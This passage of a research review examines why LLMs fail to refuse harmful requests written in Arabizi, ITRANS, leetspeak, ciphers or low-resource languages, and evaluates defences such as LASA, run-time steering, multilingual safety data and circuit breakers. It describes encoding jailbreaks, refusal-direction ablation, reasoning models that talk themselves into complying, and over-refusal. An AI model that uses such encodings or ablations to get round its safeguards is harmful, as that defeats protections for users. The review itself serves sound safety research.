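| Devanagari | 92.5 | 1.4 | 5.8 | 0.2 |
| ITRANS | 31.8 | 57.5 | 8.7 | 2.1 |
| English | 98.0 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| Leetspeak | 47.8 | 51.8 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

When the models stopped refusing, they mostly produced off-topic text, and they answered hardly any more of the requests than before. A second judge model found specific, usable harmful content in only 116 of the 548 on-topic responses, or 1.0% of all responses. No model exceeded 4.5% on any rewritten form. Each response stopped after 96 tokens, which might have cut off harmful details, but the highest rate in a smaller run with 256 tokens was 4.0%.

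The exact split is less certain for Arabizi and ITRANS because, for these two forms, two judge models agreed only about three quarters of the time on whether a response engaged with the request at all.

These results fit poorly with the simplest version of late decoding. If the meaning emerges after the harm detectors but before the output, the model should answer the request, as the invented model did when it gave directions to the library. Off-topic text suggests that the meaning never influenced the answer. Simple late decoding could explain at most the on-topic responses, which were most common when Llama-3.1-8B received ITRANS (25.5%).

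A modified version could still hold. The meaning might emerge too late for both the layers that recognise harm and the layers that plan an answer. Similarly, in a two-step question, the model can work out the first fact too late to look up the second.

### Testing comprehension without a reply

An off-topic answer could mean that the model cannot decode the text. To test this, Bin Safi showed the models a rewritten request and four possible meanings, labelled A to D, and compared the probabilities of the four letters as the next token. The models generated no text, so they could not refuse.

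The wrong options were the harmful requests closest to the right one in wording and length. Small models tend to favour certain positions (Gemma-3-1B chose B in only 2 of 180 cases), so Bin Safi presented each of 50 requests four times, with the correct answer in a different position each time. Bin Safi also discarded results where a model could not reliably pick out an exact copy of the text above the options. This removed 6 of 18 combinations of model and rewriting, including all three for Gemma-2-9B.

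Qwen3-4B chose the correct meaning for 78.5% of the Arabizi presentations. In the 12 remaining combinations, the rate of correct choices was 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points higher than the rate of responses that either answered or refused the request.

Those gaps understate the difficulty. Arabizi and ITRANS follow the sounds of the original words, so a model might match them to the options by sound without understanding either. Bin Safi therefore repeated the test with English options. Qwen3-4B's score fell to 56.5% on Arabizi, and from 96.5% to 68.5% on ITRANS. It scored 94% matching Devanagari requests to the same English options, so switching languages was not the main difficulty.

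The other problem is guessing, which earns 25% on this test but does nothing to keep a response on topic. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is $s = k + (1-k)/4$, so

$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}.$$

The table applies this correction to the scores with English options. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Arabizi: correct | Corrected for guessing | Engaged | ITRANS: correct | Corrected for guessing | Engaged |
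|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 56.5 | 42 | 4 | 68.5 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.0 | 51 | 10 | 75.5 | 67 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0 | 51 | 16 | 70.5 | 61 | 28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.0 | 41 | 32 | 61.5 | 49 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 50.5 | 34 | 20 | 47.0 | 29 | 32 |

The gap stays large in the three Qwen models, is small in Gemma-3-4B, and disappears for Llama-3.1-8B on ITRANS. The correction is rough, because a model that recognises one word can often rule out some options without decoding the whole request. Still, failure to decode seems to explain much of what happens in Llama-3.1-8B, the model most of the layer-by-layer studies use.

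### Decoding on demand

The Qwen models can often identify the meaning of a request that they do not act on. Bin Safi split the rewritten requests by whether a model had identified the meaning in at least three of the four presentations. The models refused 18.0% of the requests they had identified and 8.1% of the others. Comprehension made refusal more likely, but the models still did not refuse most of the requests they could identify.

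Bin Safi's explanation is that the models can decode these requests when asked to but usually don't when they simply respond. Unlike an ordinary user's request, the multiple-choice prompt names the script, requires the model only to identify the meaning and lists the correct meaning as an option, which makes the task much easier.

If that is right, a model can pass a comprehension test without decoding the text in the forward passes that produce its answer.

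### Which refusals depend on the usual direction?

Models still refuse some rewritten requests. To find out how, Bin Safi computed the refusal direction from requests in the original script and ablated it while the models responded to rewritten requests they had previously refused. Only five combinations had enough refusals to test.

| Model and rewriting | Requests engaged | Refusals tested | Refusals that became compliance |
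|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, Arabizi | 52% | 17 | 100% |
| Gemma-3-1B, Arabizi | 56% | 29 | 72% |
| Gemma-3-27B, Arabizi | 88% | 38 | 45% |
| Gemma-2-9B, leetspeak | 90% | 41 | 29% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, leetspeak | 88% | 46 | 0% |

Ablating a random direction of the same size removed no refusals in any of them.

Bin Safi divides these results into two regimes. When a model decodes little of the rewritten text, its few refusals depend on the usual direction. The mechanism still works, but most requests never reach it. When a model decodes the text well, its refusals depend largely on something the usual direction does not capture.

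Unfamiliar input alone probably doesn't explain the second regime, because directions transferred much better between ordinary scripts. Ablating the Arabic direction removed 51% of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals in English, whereas ablating the English direction hardly affected its refusals in leetspeak.

The table looks more like a gradual decline than two separate regimes, though. Bin Safi groups Gemma-3-27B on Arabizi with the low-comprehension cases, but the model engaged with 88% of the Arabizi requests, the same share as Llama-3.2-3B in leetspeak.

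The result for Gemma-2-9B in leetspeak also depends on the measurement. When Bin Safi ablated the English direction at layer 19 and checked for refusal phrases, the ablation removed 93.5% of refusals in English and 25.5% in leetspeak. In another test, which used layer 20 and a judge model, it removed only 26% of English refusals, no more than in leetspeak. The evidence for the second regime therefore comes mainly from Llama-3.2-3B.

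Failure to refuse a decoded request could matter more in larger models. Gemma-3-27B, the largest of the ten, had the highest rates of on-topic responses to Arabizi (14.0%) and of responses with specific harmful content (4.0%). Bin Safi suspects that stronger models may decode rewritten requests easily but lack a reliable way to refuse them. If so, safety training in more scripts should help, but it would not directly help a model that never decodes the request.

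### Why patching one position could not locate the failure

Bin Safi also used patching to look for the failure. But at the final position, the state from an unrelated harmful request restored refusal about as well as the state from the matching request. Bin Safi had decided in advance that the matching state would have to restore at least 25 percentage points more refusals than the unrelated one to count as evidence of a bottleneck specific to the request, and that a difference below 10 points would count as evidence against one.

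At the layer where the matching state worked best, the difference was below 10 points in 27 of 30 combinations and never reached 25. When Bin Safi instead chose the layer with the largest difference, two combinations passed, but they had only ten and four requests to restore.

The choice of position probably explains this. By the final position of a normal run, the model has already begun to form a refusal, and a state copied from any harmful request can supply that. In the rewritten run, the model fails to join fragments into words and words into a request. Most of that joining has to happen at earlier positions, which the patch leaves unchanged. A better experiment would copy the states at the harmful words, but this is harder because the two versions of a request usually split into different numbers of tokens.

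### Writing the request out first

If the model can decode the text but normally doesn't, making it do so should bring refusals back. Bin Safi tested this on five models, with 50 harmful requests in each rewriting. Each model first converted the request back to its original script, then received its own version as a new request in a second turn.

The share of the gap closed compares the gain with the largest gain possible. If $r$ is the refusal rate for the rewritten request, $d$ the rate after the model writes it out and $n$ the rate for the original-script request, then

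$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{d - r}{n - r}.$$

For Gemma-3-4B on ITRANS, this is (86 − 34) / (100 − 34), or 79%, the best result. The accuracy column below shows how closely the model's own version matched the original text, where 1 means the characters are identical.

| Model and rewriting | Accuracy of writing out | Refusal of rewritten request | After writing it out | Refusal of original | Gap closed |
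|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, ITRANS | 0.85 | 34% | 86% | 100% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, ITRANS | 0.90 | 32% | 66% | 84% | 65% |
| Qwen3-8B, leetspeak | 0.76 | 16% | 50% | 100% | 40% |
| Qwen3-4B, ITRANS | 0.90 | 14% | 44% | 90% | 39% |
| Gemma-3-4B, Arabizi | 0.74 | 26% | 32% | 98% | 8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Arabizi | 0.62 | 6% | 0% | 94% | −7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, leetspeak | 0.54 | 74% | 42% | 98% | −133% |

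Refusal rose in 11 of the 15 combinations, stayed the same in one and fell in three. It rose most in ITRANS, because the fixed mapping let the models convert the text accurately. In Arabizi, the models sometimes turned a harmful word into a harmless one and then answered the harmless question. Llama-3.2-3B did worse in leetspeak because it already refused most of those requests and garbled them when it wrote them out.

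Accuracy explains only part of the variation. Qwen3-4B converted ITRANS slightly more accurately than Gemma-3-4B but refused about half as often afterwards. One possible reason is that a conversion can score 0.90 and still contain a mistake in the one word that makes a request harmful.

We would expect this result if the model decodes the text in its late layers, because the written-out text enters the next run at the first layer. But the result is equally compatible with the model never decoding the text in ordinary generation. In that case, the instruction to rewrite the request causes the model to decode it, which it can do a few letters at a time over many forward passes.

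The off-topic answers favour the second explanation, at least for these models. If decoding happens late, the meaning should be present somewhere in the later layers when the model answers off topic, but nobody has yet looked for it there.

Models sometimes refuse while they are still writing out the decoded text. *Should LLM Safety Be More Than Refusing Harmful Instructions?* put harmless texts and harmful instructions through the same ciphers and asked several 2024 models to decrypt them. With a Caesar cipher, Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 99% of the harmless texts exactly, but only 64% of the harmful instructions. Its score for partial matches fell by about as much, from 1.00 to 0.65, so it seems to have either decoded an instruction fully or written something unrelated, as it would in a refusal. With the Atbash cipher, exact matches fell from 90% to 58% but the partial score stayed at 0.89,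 which looks more like small decoding errors. A test that measures comprehension by asking for the plain text can therefore count refusals as failures to decode. Bin Safi's multiple-choice test avoids that problem.

### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes out its thinking before it answers, so it can do both of Bin Safi's turns by itself. In an early example from OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), a user asked o1, the company's first reasoning model, for help hiding a business from the police. The user wrote the request in ROT-13 and told o1 not to print the decoded message. In its reasoning, o1 decoded the request into plain English, wrote that the user seemed to be using the cipher to get around its rules, and reviewed the relevant policy. It then refused.

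OpenAI had trained it to reason this way. The researchers gave a reasoning model with no safety training a set of safety policies along with prompts. They collected the responses, in which the model reasoned about the policies, and then removed the policies from the prompts. Training on these examples taught the model to recall the policies without being given them. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a second model that had access to the policies.

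OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o while refusing fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalised well to unfamiliar situations. But the ROT-13 refusal is a single example, and the announcement gives no refusal rate for encoded requests. The blogger thezvi points out in *On Deliberative Alignment* that the jailbreaks in the tests were designed against models that did not reason this way.

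Few studies have tested encoded requests with reasoning both on and off. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) did so with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, using one to six ciphers at once. With a single cipher, reasoning may have made the model safer. With two or more, attacks succeeded more often when reasoning was on, and the success rate peaked at over 65%.

Both findings make sense if reasoning mainly improves decoding. When the model could already decode the text without reasoning, writing out the decoded request puts it in a plain form that safety training is more likely to cover. When it could not, reasoning also makes a useful answer possible, so more attacks would succeed than before even if the model refused fairly often.

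A model that refused every harmful request in plain text would also refuse one in another script after writing it out plainly. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why this doesn't always happen, although it studied other kinds of request. It tested 15 models on harmful goals that were either stated outright or only implied by separate pieces of text. With no other text around them, the average share of safe outcomes was 100% for stated goals and 52% to 60% for implied ones. The models were good at piecing together harmless goals presented in the same way, so comprehension alone probably can't explain the difference. More reasoning made refusals more common but did not close the gap.

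The model may also reason its way past a refusal. Yong and Bach (2026), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, found that reasoning models trained on harmless maths or code sometimes invent innocent motives for the user and then comply. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), the internal refusal signal of poorly aligned reasoning models dropped abruptly at the last tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop.

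Timing could also cause failures across the sequence of tokens, as well as across layers. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found that in models trained to imitate another model's reasoning, small differences in the opening sentence could fully determine whether the model refused. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) reports that the final choice between refusing and complying is already readable at the start of the reasoning, and that later deliberation has limited influence. If this also applies to encoded requests, that choice may be made before the model has written out the plain text. Both studies used ordinary requests, though, and a model that has not yet decoded the text may have no basis for the choice.

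Reasoning does not reliably make models safer on ordinary harmful requests either. In *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025), turning reasoning on raised the share of harmful answers in three Qwen3 models, including from 30.9% to 41.5% in the 32-billion-parameter one. *SafeRBench* (2025) found that reasoning made the smallest and largest Qwen3 models riskier but the medium-sized ones safer. In OpenAI's (2025) tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 models resisted one type of jailbreak better with reasoning turned off.

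The content of the model's reasoning seems to matter more. xAI's *Grok 4 model card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 refused far more harmful requests when its prompt included a refusal policy, which it then discussed in its reasoning. xAI trained a later model on examples of such reasoning, using an approach similar to OpenAI's, according to the *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026).

For GPT-5, OpenAI introduced safe-completions, a form of training that focuses on whether the model's output is safe instead of classifying the user's intent. This might help with encoded requests, because a harmful answer in plain English is recognisable even if the model decoded the question late. OpenAI reports gains for safety in general, not for encoded requests.

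### Why encoded tests need harmless requests

A refusal can be as misleading as an off-topic answer. In Bin Safi's study, Gemma-3-1B refused 59% of the harmful ITRANS requests, but when asked to convert them into Devanagari, it produced a reasonable match for only 22.5%. It may have refused many requests that it could not decode.

Bin Safi counts both answers and refusals as engagement, which complicates another finding. Models that refused more harmful Arabizi requests also engaged with more harmless ones, with a correlation of 0.96, and Bin Safi takes this as a sign that refusal depends on the ability to decode the script. But a model that refused everything in Arabizi would also score highly on both measures.

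The remedy is to report separately how often a model refuses harmless requests in the same encoding. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* did this in September 2026, with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. The main encoding replaced some Latin letters with Cyrillic letters that look the same. The study defines the harm gap as the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones:

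$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}.$$

| Model | Plain: harmful refused | Plain: harmless refused | Plain: harm gap | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Encoded: harm gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

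Under the encoding, Llama stopped distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones. Yet on a test with only harmful requests, all four models would appear very safe, with Llama the safest, and Mistral would appear much safer than it was in plain text.

When asked, all four models could decode at least 88% of the harmful encoded requests and at least 78% of the harmless ones, so inability to decode was not the main cause here. It was the main cause with a second encoding, which used bold mathematical letters. Mistral could not decode any of those requests and refused all of them, both harmful and harmless.

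The wording around a request can matter as much as the encoding. These tests usually tell the model, in a sentence before the text, that the text is encoded. Adding that sentence before unaltered requests raised Llama's refusal rate for harmless ones from 10% to 83%. The sentence had almost no effect on Qwen, where the altered letters caused the loss.

The judge's instructions also affect the result. In this study, the judge counted a response as a refusal if it only repeated the encoded text or was irrelevant to the request. When two other models reviewed a sample, they classed 63% and 49% of its refusals as repetition or irrelevance. A check for repetition left the results for the Cyrillic encoding almost unchanged, but irrelevant answers still count towards the refusal rates. Bin Safi put off-topic answers in a separate group, and many jailbreak studies count every response that isn't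 a refusal as a successful attack. The same confused answer could therefore count as safe behaviour, a failure to decode or a successful attack.

Harmless controls can also reveal improvements. Tülu 3's developers released versions from three stages of its training. Between the first and the last, refusal of harmful encoded requests fell from 99% to 94%, while refusal of harmless ones fell from 79% to 48%, so the harm gap rose from 20 to 46 points. Without the harmless controls, this would have looked like a slight decline. The gap in plain text rose by almost the same amount, from 55 to 80 points, so the encoded gap remained about as far below it as before.

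Only one of the eleven attack studies the researchers surveyed reported how often a model wrongly flagged harmless requests in encoded form. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt included a harmless control in 2023, but it was a single prompt, used to check whether the model could still answer correctly.

The researchers also tested whether the encoding destroys the harm signal or leaves it intact but unused. They trained a probe on plain requests, and it separated the encoded versions of the same requests almost perfectly. On requests it had not seen in training, its score fell to between 0.62 and 0.81, below its level on plain text. The probe had partly learned to recognise individual requests, so the researchers withdrew the near-perfect result. The lower scores suggest that the encoding weakens the harm signal, but the researchers do not conclude this because they had only 100 requests of each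 kind and did not test whether the signal affects refusal.

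## Can safety be trained into the layers where meaning is shared?

Researchers use "deep" safety training to mean two things. One is training that affects more of the response than its opening. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens a model generates, so a model that has begun a harmful answer tends to finish it. To counter this, they trained models on examples in which a harmful answer breaks off into a refusal.

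The other sense concerns layers and is the one relevant to late decoding. A harm detector trained only on English should also work for Swahili if it is placed at a layer where the two languages share meaning.

### How LASA works

Yang and colleagues built their method, LASA, on this idea. It has three steps:

1. Find the semantic bottleneck, which is layer 14 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.
2. Freeze the model and train a small classifier on the states at that layer.
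3. Unfreeze the model and train it to respond in the light of the classifier's output.

The classifier adds well under 1% to the size of the model. It turns a state into a single number $z$, and $\sigma(z)$ is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. With $s = 1$ for harmful requests and $s = 0$ for harmless ones, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{classifier}} = -\big[\, s \log \sigma(z) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(z)) \,\big].$$

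The third step adapts KTO, a standard training method that learns from responses labelled desirable or undesirable. For a request $x$, a response $y$ and its label $w$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \omega(w)\; \sigma\!\left(\lambda\left(\log\frac{P_\Theta(y \mid x, z)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x, z)} - z_{\text{KL}}\right)\right)\right].$$

The fraction compares the response's probability under the model in training with its probability under a fixed reference copy. The baseline $z_{\text{KL}}$, which is unrelated to the classifier's $z$, accounts for the model's overall drift from the reference, and $\lambda$ sets how sharply the loss reacts. The weight $\omega(w)$ has to be negative for desirable responses and positive for undesirable ones for training to move the model in the right direction.

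When the classifier detects harm, the software puts a sentence in front of the response, stating that the query is harmful and that the model should refuse in the user's language. Otherwise, the model responds as usual. The model does not receive the number $z$ itself, although the formula suggests that it does.

LASA's warning enters at the first layer as plain English, so it gets around the one-way order of the forward pass, much as writing out the decoded request does. The second step leaves the bottleneck layer unchanged, and the third teaches the model to obey a warning. LASA therefore attaches a harm detector to the layer where meaning is shared, which is not quite the same as training safety into that layer.

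### Results in languages outside the training data

Yang and colleagues trained both their method and the ordinary methods only on English, Chinese and Korean, then tested them in ten languages on two sets of harmful requests. The table averages the results from the two sets and includes ORPO, which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Attack success is the percentage of harmful requests that got an unsafe answer.

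| Model | Training | Average of ten languages | Swahili | Bengali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 24.7 | 52.0 | 52.0 |
| | KTO | 4.4 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| | ORPO | 4.7 | 25.5 | 14.0 |
| | LASA | 2.8 | 12.0 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 18.8 | 71.0 | 39.5 |
| | KTO | 10.7 | 65.0 | 19.5 |
| | ORPO | 7.0 | 50.5 | 13.0 |
| | LASA | 4.1 | 19.0 | 10.5 |

Ordinary training already removes most of the unsafe answers. LASA's advantage is mostly in Swahili, which accounts for its entire lead over ORPO in Qwen. The methods are much closer in Bengali.

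Swahili also has the least reliable measurements. GPT-4o judged the answers, and when people checked 200 of its verdicts on Llama, 96.5% were correct overall but only 80% in Swahili. Some of the safe answers are barely coherent. One of Qwen's Swahili responses translates as "Sorry, I don't know what to ask for before." Such errors can't easily explain a reduction as large as 50.5% to 19%, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

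The choice of loss in the third step matters less than the classifier. Replacing KTO with ORPO or plain supervised fine-tuning left average attack success between 2.8% and 4.0% in Llama, while supervised fine-tuning without the classifier gave 8.5%. LASA brought average attack success to around 4% across Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

LASA did not reduce general ability. Llama's average score on tests of knowledge, conversation and mathematics rose from 53.2 to 53.8 in English and from 40.2 to 41.1 in other languages. But Yang and colleagues report no test of how often LASA makes a model refuse harmless requests. This is the error one would most expect, because LASA inserts an instruction to refuse whenever its classifier mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one. The classifier could also share the weakness of Balani and Panda's probes, which performed poorly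 in low-resource languages when the harmless requests sounded alarming.

### Does the classifier have to be at the bottleneck?

To test whether the layer matters, Yang and colleagues moved the classifier in Llama to two layers near the input and two near the output. The further they moved it from the bottleneck, the more often attacks succeeded. With the classifier at the final layer, 8.0% of attacks succeeded, compared with 4.4% with KTO and no classifier.

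Because the warning is written, a verdict from layer 32 enters the first layer as text just as one from layer 14 does, so it can still affect the response. If Swahili and Bengali requests had become clear only in the late layers, a late classifier should have had an advantage. It more likely did poorly because late states group mainly by language, so a classifier trained on three languages transfers badly to the others. That would fit Upadhyaya and Sikdar's finding that English shares few safety features with other languages in late layers. Late decoding is still possible, though, because this classifier would also have missed a signal that arrived late and in an unfamiliar form.

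A poor classifier does more harm than none, probably because the model comes to rely on it. During training, the classifier is presumably right nearly all the time in the three languages it covers, so the model can learn to treat a request as safe whenever there is no warning. When the classifier then misses a harmful Swahili request, the model may answer something it would otherwise have refused.

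The classifier also depends on how well the model knows the language. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, its accuracy in Swahili followed the model's score on a Swahili version of MMLU, a broad test of knowledge:

$$\text{Acc}^{\text{safety}} = c\left(1 - a\,e^{-b\,\text{Acc}^{\text{MMLU}}}\right).$$

The curve rises steeply at first and then levels off, so harm recognition improves most with the first gains in competence. The fit is almost perfect ($R^2 = 0.988$), but the paper lists only six sizes of Qwen2.5, and a curve with three adjustable numbers can fit six points closely. Larger models are also better at most things, so the curve can't show that knowing Swahili improves harm recognition. Similar curves for Thai and for Qwen3 fit somewhat less well.

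*Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (Atil, Passonneau and Morstatter, 2025) reports a related pattern in six models without LASA. Models gave fewer unsafe answers in languages where their general accuracy was higher, with a rank correlation of −0.70. But competence in a language also helps a model follow a disguised request. When harmful requests were rewritten as logical formulas, Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 80% of them in English and 12% in Swahili, possibly because it could not follow the Swahili ones.

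### When the meaning forms after the bottleneck

LASA requires a request's meaning to be present at the classifier's layer. Yang and colleagues came closest to testing this limit, using requests written partly in emoji. In some, each emoji stood almost directly for a word, as a picture of books might stand for "library". In others, the model had to infer the meaning in several steps, as it would to get "library" from an owl, a lamp and a finger on the lips.

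| Training | Emoji close to the words | Meaning must be inferred |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 33% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4% | 10% |
| KTO | 7% | 15% |
| ORPO | 3% | 4% |
| LASA | 3% | 11% |

LASA matched the best ordinary method when the emoji were easy, but when they were hard, attacks succeeded against LASA nearly three times as often as against that method. Yang and colleagues conclude that semantic alignment works less well when a request only implies the harm.

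The comparison is less damaging to LASA than it first appears, because LASA used KTO's loss and did better than KTO alone. The paper does not test LASA with ORPO's loss on emoji. It also does not include harmless emoji requests, so ORPO's 4% might come from refusing anything that looks strange. The scoring is doubtful too. The paper labels one response to a hard prompt unsafe but elsewhere describes it as safe, because the model had mistaken the emoji for a harmless exercise in assessing risk.

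Even so, a middle-layer anchor can't help with meaning that forms after it in the same pass. In the invented 32-layer model from earlier, the meaning of a ciphered question emerges at layer 18. A classifier at layer 14 would receive only fragments of letters and wouldn't flag the question, so a model trained to rely on the classifier would answer.

Moving the classifier to layer 20 would solve the timing problem, because its warning re-enters at layer 1. But states in late layers vary so much between languages that the classifier would probably need training examples in the cipher. Another option is to keep the classifier at layer 14 and apply it to the response as the model writes it. If the model answers in plain English, the meaning of its words should reach layer 14 in time. If the model decodes the text only when asked, as Bin Safi suspects for some scripts, no layer would contain the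 meaning until the model wrote it out.

The bottleneck calculation could help distinguish these cases. A researcher could add the ciphered version of each request as another "language" and see at which layer it joins the others. If it joined at layer 20 in a model where Swahili joins at layer 14, that would be direct evidence of late decoding. If it never joined, there would be no layer where the cipher shares meaning with the other languages, and so none for LASA to use.

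### Correcting the signal at run time

Aziz and colleagues start from the view that the harm signal exists in low-resource languages but is too low to trigger a refusal. Their repair leaves the model's weights alone and adjusts its states while it runs:

1. Compute a harmfulness direction for each of ten widely used languages, and combine them into ten main axes.
2. Train a classifier on the position of each request's state along those axes, at the layer where ablation reduces refusal most.
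3. Choose the classifier's threshold, either from the widely used languages alone or with the help of 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language.
4. Add the pooled harmfulness direction if the classifier labels a request harmful, and ablate it if not.

The amount added, $\lambda$, is the gap between the upper quartile of harmful scores and the lower quartile of harmless scores in the widely used languages:

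$$\lambda = Q_{0.75}(\text{harmful}) - Q_{0.25}(\text{harmless}).$$

In the earlier example of a model that refuses anything scoring above 50, the English harmful scores ran from 60 to 100 and the harmless ones from 0 to 40. The quartiles are 90 and 10, so the method would add their difference, 80. A harmful request that scored 25 in the low-resource language would rise to 105, and the model would refuse it. But if the classifier mislabelled a harmless request scoring 10 as harmful, its score would rise to 90 and the model would refuse that too. Adding 80 takes any of these scores above 50, so the outcome depends almost entirely on the classifier.

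Aziz and colleagues measure success by selectivity, another name for the harm gap. They compare their method with two existing methods that also add vectors at run time. CAST adds a vector when a similarity score crosses a threshold, and AdaSteer adjusts the vector's strength for each prompt. The table shows percentages averaged over three models and six low-resource languages. CAST and AdaSteer used the same training examples as the version in the third row.

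| Method | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified models | 43.9 | 9.9 | 34.0 |
| Calibrated classifier, no target-language examples | 54.5 | 10.1 | 44.4 |
| Calibrated classifier, 32 examples of each kind | 67.2 | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| CAST | 51.9 | 18.3 | 33.6 |
| AdaSteer | 59.6 | 52.8 | 6.8 |

On this measure, CAST did no better than the unmodified models. AdaSteer raised refusal of harmful requests mainly by making the models refuse far more requests of every kind.

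When the calibrated classifier mislabels a harmful request as harmless, the method removes any harm signal and can cancel a refusal that the model would otherwise have given. Without target-language examples, this reduced Llama's refusal of harmful Khmer requests from 44.8% to 25.3% and its average selectivity from 26.6 to 19.0. With the 64 examples, average selectivity rose to 41.5.

The method's other side effects were small. Scores on a multilingual version of MMLU stayed level or rose slightly, and generation took 0.7% to 2.2% longer. The method also worked on harmful requests, many about local subjects, in five varieties of Indonesian and related languages. Refusal rose from 6% to 68% in Qwen, from 15% to 89% in Gemma and from 16% to 60% in Llama. The method requires access to the model's internal states, so people who use a closed model through an interface cannot use it.

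In Llama, this classifier sits at layer 10, four layers before the bottleneck, so it may be classifying the request before the languages have fully converged. This gap can't be the only reason the classifier transfers badly in Llama, because Qwen has the same gap and transfer worked well there. Moving the classifier to layer 14 would still be worth trying. But by layer 14 the pass is already beyond layer 10, where the added direction probably has most influence, so the software would have to run the prompt twice or return the verdict as text, as LASA does.

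### Training in more languages

A simpler response to mismatched generalisation is to widen the safety data. Extending the data to more languages requires translation, but a well-trained model often refuses to translate harmful requests. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, got around this by replacing the harmful phrases in each English request with labelled blanks. A model translated the remaining template, then filled the blanks with either harmful or harmless terms in the target language. Each template therefore produced harmful and harmless requests with nearly the same wording. In total, the method produced more than a million prompts in 44 languages.

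They trained several models on this data in two stages, first on example responses and then on preferences between each model's own responses. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B as percentages.

| Measurement | Before | After the first stage | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, 60 languages | 15.9 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| Refusal of matched harmless requests | 4.5 | 14.1 | 5.3 |
| Refusal on OR-Bench, a separate test of over-refusal | 4.6 | 35.7 | 24.8 |
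| MMLU | 72.0 | 65.2 | 63.6 |
| GSM8K, a test of school mathematics | 84.0 | 67.9 | 68.5 |

The second stage reversed almost all of the rise in refusals on the matched requests, but not on OR-Bench. Neuwinger and colleagues calculate that about 20% of OR-Bench prompts are harmful, so some of the added refusals there may be correct. The losses in general ability are harder to justify, though the researchers suggest that the quality of the general instruction data may have caused the fall in mathematics performance, in which case better data might avoid it.

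The effect on unnecessary refusals also varied between models. Apertus-8B, an open Swiss model, refused 82.6% of OR-Bench prompts before this training and 34.6% afterwards, while the success rate of attacks on it fell from 10.3% to 1.4%. Olmo-3-7B's refusal rate on the matched harmless requests rose from 2.7% to 19.8%.

The safety gains were almost as large in languages that the training data left out, whereas the ordinary methods in LASA's comparison transferred poorly from three languages to Swahili. A model can learn separate cues for each of three languages, but training on 44 may make it easier to attach refusal to features that the languages share. Broad training might therefore put safety into the shared layers without anyone choosing a layer to target. This is a guess, because Neuwinger and colleagues did not examine the models' layers.

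*MPO* (2025) measures how strongly the model prefers a safe response to an unsafe one in its dominant language, then trains the model to match that gap in other languages. In the LASA comparison, 29.5% of Swahili attacks still succeeded against Llama after MPO training, but this was a hard test because Swahili was not among the training languages.

In all such studies, refusals that remain from a model's original training can be mistaken for transfer. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) addresses this by ablating the refusal direction, then training the model to refuse again using data in 12 European languages. Neuwinger and colleagues cite its finding that refusal training in English alone transfers unevenly.

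Wider safety data will not necessarily help with rewritten scripts, because, as Bin Safi argues, models often don't decode them when they simply respond.

### Rerouting and disturbing internal states

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, aim at the harmful answer instead of the request. Their method fine-tunes the model so that the internal states it would need for writing harmful text turn into something useless. If $h$ is a state in the original model and $\tilde{h}$ the state in the new one, the loss is

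$$\mathcal{L} = c_s\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\cos(h_s, \tilde{h}_s)\big) + c_r\,\lVert h_r - \tilde{h}_r \rVert_2.$$

The subscript $s$ marks harmful text and $r$ marks text the model should still handle normally. The first term pushes the new states for harmful text until they are perpendicular to the old ones. The ReLU function, which replaces negative values with zero, stops the push there. The second term keeps the states for the other text where they were. Over training, the weight $c_s$ falls by half while $c_r$ rises from zero to the same value.

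The original models refuse most harmful requests, so Zou and colleagues found it practical to delete the requests from the training examples and keep only the harmful answers. The model therefore learns to break down while producing a harmful answer, whatever led to it. This connects the two senses of depth, because the method changes the model's internal states and takes effect at whatever point in the response the harm occurs.

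It also makes the timing of decoding much less important, because a plain English answer is recognisable even if the model decoded the request too late to refuse it. The protection might fail if the model also answers in the cipher.

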